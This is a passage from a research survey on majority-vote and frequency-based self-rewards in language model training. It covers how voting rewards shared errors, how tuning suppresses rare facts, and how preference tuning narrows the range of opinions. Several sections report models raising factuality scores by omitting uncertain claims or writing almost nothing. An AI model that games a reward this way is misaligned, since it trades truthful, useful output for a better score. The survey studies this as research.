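A wrong answer can be the most frequent one for reasons other than being more famous than the right one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors regardless of cause, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and checked whether all of them had the same meaning as the original. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much less frequent, but errors that stayed the same did not, and on SciQ they became slightly more common.

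As models get larger, a growing share of their remaining mistakes are therefore ones that a vote can't correct. A majority-vote reward would do little further harm on these questions, because the model already gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and GRPO gives no signal when all samples agree. The test requires complete agreement at a low sampling temperature, so it doesn't measure the more worrying cases, where a wrong answer is the most frequent but the right one still appears.

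Such errors can depend on how a question is worded. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a model that repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime but gave the right answer to three rewordings of the question. Calderon's team found no significant overall difference between two styles of wording, but answers to individual questions could still have changed a lot. A vote on one wording can therefore reward a mistake that the model would not make on another.

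Different models seldom repeat each other's consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama-3.1-70B also always gave that answer in only 9.6% of cases. If famous names were the main cause, the overlap would probably be larger, because the same people and places are famous in both models' training text. The comparison is not decisive, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have known many of the answers. Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes, but suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later tuning.

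Agreement on errors can be much higher in a specialised subject tested by multiple choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple choice exaggerates such agreement because there are only a few wrong options to choose from. The result also compares different models, so it doesn't directly measure how often one model's samples agree.

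When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions from MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases were exceptional, and most of the key was right. But researchers studying rare facts would need to check the answer key carefully before counting strong agreement as a shared misconception.

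### Where voting lowers accuracy

The clearest contrast between tests comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested three of them again with their written reasoning suppressed. For each question they drew 16 samples. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite popular misconceptions. The results for the base model, before any later tuning, are typical in direction:

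| Test | Single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.0% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| MATH, geometry problems | 20.5% | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |

Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 4.0 points. Low ability can't be the whole reason, because voting still helped the base model on geometry, where only a fifth of its samples were right. As the last two columns show, when at least one sample was right, the right answer won the vote 85% of the time on GSM8K, 49% on geometry and only 30% on TruthfulQA. On a fifth of all TruthfulQA questions, the base model gave a correct minority answer that a majority-vote reward would have made less likely.

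Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the model converging on the misconception each question was designed to test. The explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it. It also fits the fully tuned models better than the base model. By the paper's measure, 16 answers to a TruthfulQA question amounted to about 3.8 distinct ones for the base model, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for the tuned models. Single-sample accuracy was only 7–12% throughout, so the method of matching and grading answers may also have affected the result. The 16 comparisons are not independent, since all the models descend from the same base and answered the same questions.

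Many TruthfulQA questions are about familiar topics on which a false belief is widespread, so the right answer competes with a popular wrong one. This is the famous-rival pattern, with a false belief in place of a famous name. Because TruthfulQA is not a test of obscure subjects, it doesn't show how common the pattern is among long-tail facts.

Voting can also do harm on many questions while average accuracy rises. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems improved a great deal. On the worst-affected problem, voting lowered Qwen's chance of a right answer by 47 points, so at least 47% of its samples were right,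 yet the right answer usually lost the vote. These results again show that a wrong answer can be common enough to outvote the right one, but because the problems test scientific reasoning, they don't show how often this happens with rare facts.

A more direct test would measure the vote's accuracy separately for popular and obscure subjects, along with the share of samples that gave the most common wrong answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* comes close, with eight answers per question and a page-view count for every fact. But its grading separates right answers from wrong ones without recording which wrong answers match.

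### A pull that many questions would share

If a model often chooses the better-known of two names, wrong votes about obscure composers, minor battles and small towns would all reward that habit, and larger batches would not average it out. Wrong votes could then have a shared direction, which Wilson and colleagues did not find in mathematics.

It is uncertain how strong such a common component would be. Naming Bengio and naming Kaplan are different mistakes, and training on one need not encourage the other unless the model has something like a general preference for famous names. Results on PopMCQ, the multiple-choice test by Abdallah's team, suggest at most a modest preference of that kind. The consistent errors of Qwen and Llama also overlap little, which is evidence against a strong bias common to all models. A single model could still have its own bias, which would be enough to align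 its errors across questions.

The mix of questions would also matter. The famous name is often right on questions about famous subjects, so even gold rewards could strengthen the habit of giving it if a batch contained few questions about obscure subjects. With more of those questions, gold rewards would correct the habit, but majority votes would still reinforce it wherever the famous name was the most common answer.

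## What tuning does to rare facts the model already holds

Training can stop a model from giving a rare fact in three ways. Deletion destroys the information, so no question or amount of sampling will bring it out. Suppression leaves the information in the parameters, but the model nearly always gives another answer. In omission, the model declines to answer or leaves the detail out of a longer text. Someone who asks only once can't tell deletion from suppression, but a suppressed fact can come back without anyone teaching it to the model again.

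No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model with a majority-vote reward on facts ranked by popularity. The evidence comes from related work on training with rewards based on known correct answers to factual questions, tuning that favours claims the model is confident about, and the ordinary tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Gold rewards bring rare answers forward

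Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. They used GRPO with a gold reward. Each model gave five answers to each question, and a larger model compared them with the known right answer. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so memorising the training answers could not raise the scores. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

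| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The relative gain averages about 27% over the 12 combinations of model and test. Scores on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, improved for all three models. Scores on SimpleQA, a very hard set of factual questions, did not. The models got only about one in 20 SimpleQA questions right before tuning, so the reward had few correct answers to reinforce.

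The PopQA gains may not all come from better recall of obscure facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers produced at least 70% of the same gains, though it did little on Natural Questions. PopQA builds its questions from a small set of templates, so a model can score higher by learning what kind of answer fits each template. Yang and colleagues also don't break down the PopQA results by popularity.

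Some of the measured gain probably also reflects clearer answers. In a check of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the grading model's count of right answers rose from 45 to 59, while the human count rose from 56 to 64. The samples are small, but they suggest that the real improvement is somewhat smaller than reported.

To find out which failures training corrected, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model. They then looked at questions from Natural Questions that the model had got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. Training corrected about 52% of these failures where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, and about 84% where at least 65 had been right. Even where none had been right, it corrected between 6% and 13%, although the model had never trained on those facts.

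Most of the improvement came from raising the probability of correct answers that the untrained model could already produce but rarely did. One or two samples from a trained model were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 samples from the untrained one. The difference nearly disappeared with 256 samples from each, and the same happened on PopQA.

To see which training questions helped, Yang and colleagues sorted the questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA by how many of the 128 samples were right, and trained separate models on equally large subsets. The figures below give the share of the full improvement that each subset achieved alone.

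| Right answers among 128 samples | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the subsets largely teach the same thing. Questions with no right answer in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data. They can still earn rewards, because a right answer with a 0.5% chance per sample has about an even chance of missing from all 128. Such an answer has an 18% chance of appearing at least once over eight passes with five samples each, and each appearance makes the next more likely.

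### What a vote would reward on the same questions

In the untrained models, the most frequent of 32 sampled answers was only slightly more accurate than the single most likely answer, so sharpening alone would add little accuracy. Results were about the same with anywhere from 8 to 64 samples.

A larger gain would have to come from training on other questions. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that practice on other facts can help a model recall when a particular bridge opened, provided that the model has stored the year. Their trained models did better on facts that had never appeared in training. This strengthens the argument that shared parameters can rescue correct minority answers, at least when the training uses gold rewards.

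A model rewarded by vote would learn from a different set of questions. When well over half the samples give the right answer, a vote nearly always assigns the same rewards as the gold answer, but these questions were the least useful for training. When none of 128 samples gives the right answer, a vote will usually reward a wrong one. If the right answer finally appears in one of five samples and the other four agree on an error, the vote penalises the right answer as strongly as a gold reward would favour it.

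Voting would not necessarily lose 83% of the improvement. If wrong answers to the hard questions are scattered, their updates may largely cancel out, and the model could still learn something useful from easier questions. The hard questions may also help by training a model to look past the first familiar name. If so, voting on them would train it to accept that name. Nobody has tested what the models learn from these questions, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown.

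Voting on facts also requires a program that recognises different forms of the same answer, such as "J. S. Bach" and "Johann Sebastian Bach". When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, the gains on Natural Questions shrank from 13–16 points to 1–4. When a right answer has several common forms, a vote that counted exact strings would split its support among them.

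The closest experiments with actual votes did not use graded facts. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) applied TTRL for 30 steps to tasks in mathematics and other areas, and found little or no gain where the model lacked relevant knowledge. One model's scores rose by 21 and 28 points on two tasks but by only 0.3 points, to 1.8%, on a third. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a worse outcome for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, where nearly every vote was wrong. The leading answer's share of the samples approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Something similar might happen on SimpleQA, where about one answer in 20 is right.

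*Beyond Math and Code* grades facts by popularity, but it counts how often the names in a sentence occur together in a large text collection, not how often the model gives the same answer. Among the sampled sentences, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. A reward based only on these counts would have penalised that 24%. The method also rewards correct final answers, which partly protects such facts.

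### Leaving uncertain subjects out

Longer texts allow another kind of loss, because a model can raise its score by saying less. The best-known early example is Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write several biographies of the same person, then used GPT-3.5 to split each biography into claims and turn each claim into a question. A language model answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of those responses that gave the most common answer, and a biography's score was the average over its claims. They then trained the model to make the higher-scoring biography in each pair more likely, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

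This score measures how uncertain the model is about the question, not whether the claim agrees with the most common answer. If 9 of 20 answers give 1889 as the year a bridge opened and 6 give 1887, a text with either year gets 0.45 for that claim. The method therefore treats the right and wrong years equally but favours leaving the year out. If the text has two other claims that score 0.95 each, it averages 0.78 with the year and 0.95 without it.

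Tian and colleagues compared this with a version that checked claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before factuality tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1, confidence score | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
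| Llama-1, Wikipedia score | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2, before factuality tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2, confidence score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

In the Llama-1 biographies, tuning on the confidence score removed about three quarters of the errors but also 23% of the correct facts. Tuning on the Wikipedia score removed nearly as many errors while adding correct facts, so improving accuracy did not require losing them. Tuning on the confidence score did increase correct facts in Llama-1's medical answers and in biographies by the chat version of Llama-2, where they rose from 19.0 to 20.9.

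The tests covered well-known people and common medical conditions, so they can't show what happened to obscure ones. The mechanism suggests that obscure subjects would fare worse, because a model's answers about them tend to vary more.

A later method rewards recurrence more directly. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, sampled 30 responses per question and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A response gained a point for each sentence whose group had at least two members and lost a point for every other sentence, so a true but unusual statement counted against the response that contained it. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

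The paper's results for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, show the downside. The last column of the table is the number of claims in a biography multiplied by the share that were correct, so it is only approximate.

| Phi-3 on biographies | Claims | Share correct | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88.4 | 41.7% | 37 |
| Sentences must occur twice | 67.1 | 51.8% | 35 |
| Sentences must occur three times | 48.7 | 50.4% | 25 |
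| No penalty for sentences that don't recur | 99.7 | 46.9% | 47 |

Requiring three occurrences instead of two removed about 10 correct claims per biography and did not improve accuracy. Dropping the penalty for unusual sentences added about 12 correct claims and about 21 incorrect ones. This is the clearest evidence so far that a frequency-based self-reward can remove true statements because they are rare among the samples. However, this evidence concerns rare statements rather than rare subjects, and the main results do not separate famous people from obscure ones.

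The loss also depended on the model. Llama-3-8B, whose samples were more consistent, went from about 34 to 39 correct claims per biography under the same method. Chen and colleagues suggest that Phi-3 wrote less because its less consistent samples led the method to favor shorter responses. If that is right, the same model could write more about subjects it has learned well and little or nothing about those it has learned poorly.

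*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) found this same pattern with a different reward, using a separate model to critique claims. It grouped people by popularity and found that, after tuning, the model gave less information about unfamiliar people and more about popular ones. The model also refused more often to write about rare subjects, while almost never refusing for well-known ones. Refusal is often right when a model doesn't know the answer, so some of this is an improvement. It is a loss where the model would otherwise have given true information.

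Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding accuracy alone consistently reduced the number of relevant facts their models covered. They added a reward for covering facts that appeared in at least one of eight samples from the original model and that Wikipedia supported. This discourages models from staying silent, but a fact with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from about two thirds of such eight-sample sets, so the rarest knowledge still gets little protection.

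These results all depend on how researchers count facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-ran five later tuning methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they compared all five on one base model with the same tests, none did significantly better than the untuned model, apart from one small gain and one artifact. The artifact came from FAITH, which produced the most accurate biographies (37.4% of claims supported, against 35.1% before tuning) by cutting the average response from 27.6 claims to 0.6. The researchers attribute this mainly to training on very short answers, in a version that left out part of the original method.

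An automatic checker also counts a true claim as an error when it can't find a source, which seems especially likely for obscure subjects. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Some of the "errors" that factuality tuning removes may therefore be true, and the counts of correct facts may understate how many are lost.

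### False details that training strengthens

A reward for the right final answer can also teach a model false facts. When a model reasons before it answers, GRPO makes the entire rewarded response more likely, including any mistakes in its reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect in six open models trained on questions from TriviaQA and about stories and articles.

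Researchers collected false statements from the reasoning in rewarded responses, turned each into a multiple-choice question and gave these questions to successive versions of the model. After the update, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. Between 25% and 55% of reasoning sentences contained false statements, depending on the model and the questions.

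Whether the model corrected itself later in the same response made almost no difference. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives right answers the largest advantages when there are few of them. The effect lasted through a second pass over the data, and a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) reduced it by only about half a point. When the options included "None of the above", the models also became about seven points less likely to choose it.

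A majority-vote reward would presumably do the same to the reasoning behind every leading answer. When the vote is wrong, it would also reward a false final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test this. Their multiple-choice test could also exaggerate the effect, because picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But the probability of generating the false statements also rose sharply after the update, so the format can't fully explain the effect.

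Sharpening therefore describes only part of what happens to factual knowledge. Training strengthens answers the model already tends to give, but it can also strengthen a false detail the model generated in passing. That detail could later make a rare fact harder to recall, although the experiment did not measure this.

### Erased or harder to reach

After ordinary tuning, it is difficult to tell whether a model has lost a fact. Badhe and colleagues describe an "alignment tax" on long-tail knowledge, which they attribute to reward models trained on small datasets dominated by common subjects. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested for such a loss by comparing base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They asked the models for the areas of 100 places in several wordings, drew 8 to 12 samples for each, and counted an answer as right if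 it was within 5% of the true area.

| Model | Most frequent answer right, base | Most frequent answer right, tuned | Right answer in any sample, base | Right answer in any sample, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

The two Gemma 3 models lost far more than the other two, so the damage depends on how a model is tuned. The chat format did not cause the Gemma 3 losses, because the tuned models' most frequent answer was right no more often when Khalil and Mourad gave them the same unfinished sentences as the base models. In their full system, which drew at least 64 samples and used worked examples, replacing base models with tuned ones lowered the overall score by 8.5 points for each Gemma 3 model and 1.6 for Mistral Nemo, and left it unchanged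 for Gemma 2.

A dozen samples can't establish that the Gemma 3 models forgot the answers, which is how Khalil and Mourad interpret the results. An answer with a 1% probability will be missing from 12 samples 89% of the time, but from 256 samples only 8% of the time. Tuned models also tend to repeat themselves, so 12 samples may contain only a few different guesses. The comparison shows that tuning can make correct answers unlikely to appear in ordinary sampling, but not whether the models still store them. It also doesn't isolate the effect of any particular reward.

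The simplest test for suppression is to draw more samples. If the right answer appears repeatedly in 256 samples but not in 12, the model has probably kept the fact. If it still doesn't appear, the model may have lost the fact or may just produce it more rarely. A single correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model that guesses among many possible years will eventually hit the right one.

Changing the prompt can reveal facts that a model otherwise fails to recall. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models recalled fragile facts only when the prompt closely matched the text they had learned from. The storage test that Calderon and colleagues used similarly gives the model the passage that leads up to the fact. Nobody appears to have run that test before and after majority-vote training. Khalil and Mourad tried unfinished sentences, which did not restore the Gemma 3 models' recall,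 but these prompts were much less specific than an original passage.

Retraining provides the strongest evidence that a model can still store an answer that is missing from its samples. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, some right answers that never appeared in 128 samples became the model's first choice after it had trained only on other facts. A few may have been lucky guesses or the result of better answer habits, but it would be hard to explain all of them without stored knowledge. Most of these questions stayed wrong, however, and the test can't show whether those facts were deeply suppressed or never learned.

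The choice of retraining data also affects factual accuracy. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports simulations in which fine-tuning on the most popular facts led to about 10% better factual accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap appeared even when the model had already memorised all the facts, so tuning can change how well a model retrieves knowledge it already holds. This seems to conflict with the finding that the hardest questions helped most under gold rewards. A likely reason is that fine-tuning makes a model imitate an answer it might never have given, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens a right answer that the model has produced itself.

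Majority-vote training seems more likely to suppress a rare fact than to delete it. The vote directly lowers an answer's probability only when that answer appears among the samples, so this effect weakens as the answer becomes rare. Updates from other questions could still damage the stored fact, but no experiment has measured by how much.

Suppression is still a serious loss if training continues with the same reward. An answer that no longer appears among the samples can't win a vote, however well the model has stored it, and one that appears only occasionally will nearly always lose. A gold reward can begin to restore the answer after it appears just once.

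## What tuning does to the range of opinions

A gold reward can restore a suppressed fact, but it can't do the same for a suppressed opinion because nobody can write an answer key for questions on which people reasonably disagree. Whether tuning has damaged a model's range of opinions therefore depends on what that range should have been.

Researchers use at least three standards to judge a model's range of opinions. The model might match a population, so that if 30% of people want a republic, about 30% of its answers favour one. It might set out several views within each answer, or answer from whatever perspective the user states. A model can meet one standard and fail another. If it always replies with the same balanced essay, it presents several views, but repeated sampling will find no variety. A model that argues for a monarchy unless told otherwise doesn't match the population, but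 it may still argue well for a republic on request.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should adapt to each user. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, tuning on their combined ratings produces a model that answers directly, which suits the 40% badly. The problem grows with the number of such choices. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea accepts that a personalized model could trap people in filter bubbles or manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that apply to everyone.

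### From a majority to near-unanimity

Developers usually tune assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. DPO has the same optimum as this penalized objective.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does when people disagree. Their example is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. Suppose 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If one score per option can account for all the comparisons, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of the option's share,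 plus a constant. The tuned model's optimal probabilities are then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer option $y$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is its probability before tuning. If the starting model favours none of the four options, the formula gives the following results.

| $\beta$ | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes |
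|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the model reproduces the shares. At 0.5, the formula squares each share before rescaling, and at 0.1 it raises each to the tenth power. Developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues.

Real training may not reach this optimum, so the bottom row shows which way training shifts the model, not how a finished model will behave. Starting with a model more favourable to education would help little at such settings. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the starting model would have to prefer education to a higher minimum wage by about 25,000 to one for the two to end up equally likely.

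A frequency-based self-reward also concentrates the answers. Suppose a model gives the four views in the proportions 55, 20, 15 and 10. Two random samples agree with probability 0.375, so under the agreement reward only the minimum wage gains share. Without a penalty, it eventually reaches 100%. The preference reward with $\beta$ at 0.5, by contrast, would leave education at 11% however long training lasted. A penalty towards the original model also protects less under the majority-vote reward. With $\beta$ at 1, the minimum wage would rise from 55% to 77%.

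Preference tuning strengthens the view most common among the people who compared the answers, whereas self-rewards strengthen the view most common among the model's own samples.

### Where variety disappears

The experiments below show how tuning affects the range of a model's answers, but none of them rewards a model for agreeing with itself on opinion questions. Any conclusion about self-rewards therefore has to be inferred from other kinds of tuning.

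Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of when variety disappears. Their Olmo 3 models are also the ones in which voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. All the models were trained from one base model. The Think line learned to reason from answers written by two other language models, while the Instruct line learned from a wider mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other models had reinforcement learning only.

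The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured variety mainly by the average distance between these embeddings. One of the 15 tests took its prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people from many backgrounds had with language models, often about values and contested topics. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

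| After this stage | Think, all tests | Think, PRISM | Instruct, all tests | Instruct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 25% | 62% | 35% |
| DPO | 34% | 22% | 39% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 22% | 34% | 22% |

The Think and Instruct lines both ended with 78% less variety on PRISM than the base model, and most of the loss came before any preference tuning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its broader data raised variety on PRISM from 25% to 35% of the base model's level, but DPO then removed all of that gain. Switching off the Think model's written reasoning hardly changed its variety on PRISM, so reasoning before answering did not cause the narrowness.

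The models tuned only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and between 90% and 98% on PRISM. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves the range of opinions, because most of these models were rewarded for mathematics, code or following instructions, which would do little to change how they discuss contested topics. Some losses were also far larger than the average. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, three of the six models lost between 44% and 51% of their variety.

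Distance between embeddings is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, since two essays can share most of their content and reach opposite conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues also measured contradictions between answers. On PRISM, the finished Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's did not. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. They also stress that their measures can't identify which perspectives have disappeared.

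### Gold rewards narrow the range too

Some narrowing would happen even with a perfect answer key. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, and eight attempts are wrong, six are right by a common method and two are right by an unusual one. A reward based on the answer key gives all eight correct attempts the same advantage, but it reinforces the common method six times and the unusual one twice. In a simplified case where each method has its own adjustable score, the common method's score rises three times as much, so its lead grows. If each method's probability instead grew at a rate equal to its advantage, the ratio between the two methods would stay at three to one. The size of the effect therefore depends on how training turns rewards into updates.

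The Instruct line, for example, had 82% of the base model's variety on GSM8K's school math problems before reinforcement learning with checked answers, and 45% after it. Part of that drop is an improvement, because wrong solutions disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers alone. For mathematics, they attribute between 57% and 64% of the variety lost over the whole of tuning to narrowing among those answers. The Think line had almost no variety left on GSM8K before reinforcement learning and lost hardly any more during it.

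A reward based on gold answers stops changing the model once every sample is correct, even if the samples use different methods. On mathematics, a majority vote over final answers behaves in much the same way, because two methods that reach the same number count as one answer. On opinions, the vote would count each view as a separate answer, so it would keep changing the model until every sample gave the same view.

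### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do so after a model has had one-sided training. They used everyday dilemmas from CDEval, a set of questions about cultural values such as individualism against collectivism. Each question offers two actions, one for each side of a value. The tests covered GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model. For each of six values, they trained one copy of each model towards one side and another copy towards the opposite side. They left all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

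Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-back questions when the prompt named no perspective, as intended. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. RLHF (the reinforcement learning from human comparisons described above) and DPO had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them worse. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' answers in their own words shifted the same way. This happened later, so for a while some models could still argue for a position that they no longer picked from a list.

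Mostly, the models no longer identified which action matched which perspective. In fewer cases, they identified the right action but didn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the final Llama models, which could hardly be steered, to say which action expressed which perspective. Their accuracy at this and their rate of following instructions both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The instructions in the two tasks were worded similarly, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the other perspective rather than deleted it.

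The researchers deliberately made these training labels one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model learns from real people who disagree. It may be closer to what a majority-vote reward would do. Suppose a model takes the individualist side in 55% of its samples on each of many questions. With 64 samples per vote, that side gets more than half the samples about three quarters of the time, and its advantage grows during training. The reward could turn a mild lean into nearly one-sided training.

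### Evidence of smaller or reversible losses

Other measurements show much less damage. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the base and tuned versions of models with up to 10 billion parameters. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 different arguments about a question and used GPT-4o to label the values behind each argument. They then measured how far a compression program could shrink the arguments that shared a value, since repetitive text shrinks more. On survey topics such as crime and health, most models' arguments were about as varied after tuning as before, or slightly less so. On everyday dilemmas the changes were also small, and one model's arguments became slightly more varied.

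This is compatible with the 78% loss on PRISM because the two tests measure different kinds of variety. Nair and Wang asked for several different arguments in one response and pooled them across many questions. The PRISM test sampled separate answers to the same question. A model can therefore retain a wide range of arguments and still give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Compression is also a crude measure because it detects repeated wording, not repeated ideas.

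The same study found that arguments for the values a model favoured less were less varied, probably in part because those values appeared in fewer situations. The finding still suggests that overall variety could hold steady while arguments for an unpopular value become less varied. The values that models favoured in short choices correlated only weakly with those they put first in long answers. A vote on one-word answers might therefore affect essays less than expected, although the one-sided training on multiple-choice questions did carry over to free text.

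Tuning can also widen a model's range. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. They measured the probability that two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's probability by that of people in the same demographic group. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and a higher ratio means they are too concentrated. In the income-inequality example, two random people agree with probability 0.375, so the tuned model would have a ratio of about 1.8 with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 2.7 with $\beta$ at 0.1.

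Three of the four models, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 survey answers, the median was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. However, small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that began closest to the human spread, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

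A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the right views are present. If a model answered "lower taxes" 55% of the time and "a higher minimum wage" 10% of the time, its ratio would still be 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right spread, but the reverse does not follow. Their prompts also named a demographic group and listed the possible answers, so the result may not hold in ordinary conversation. They did no reward training afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether the restored spread would survive it.

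### Data, averaging and optimisation

At least three things can narrow a model's opinions, and they need different remedies. The examples a model learns from may contain few views. The reward may combine the preferences of people who disagree into one score. And training may push so hard towards the highest score that small differences in score determine which opinions the model expresses.

Most of the loss in the Olmo 3 results occurred while the models were imitating other models' answers, which suggests that those examples were the main cause. The answers people are given to compare can be just as narrow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Some answers were written to express traditional or secular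 values, and others to emphasise self-expression or economic and physical security. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests.

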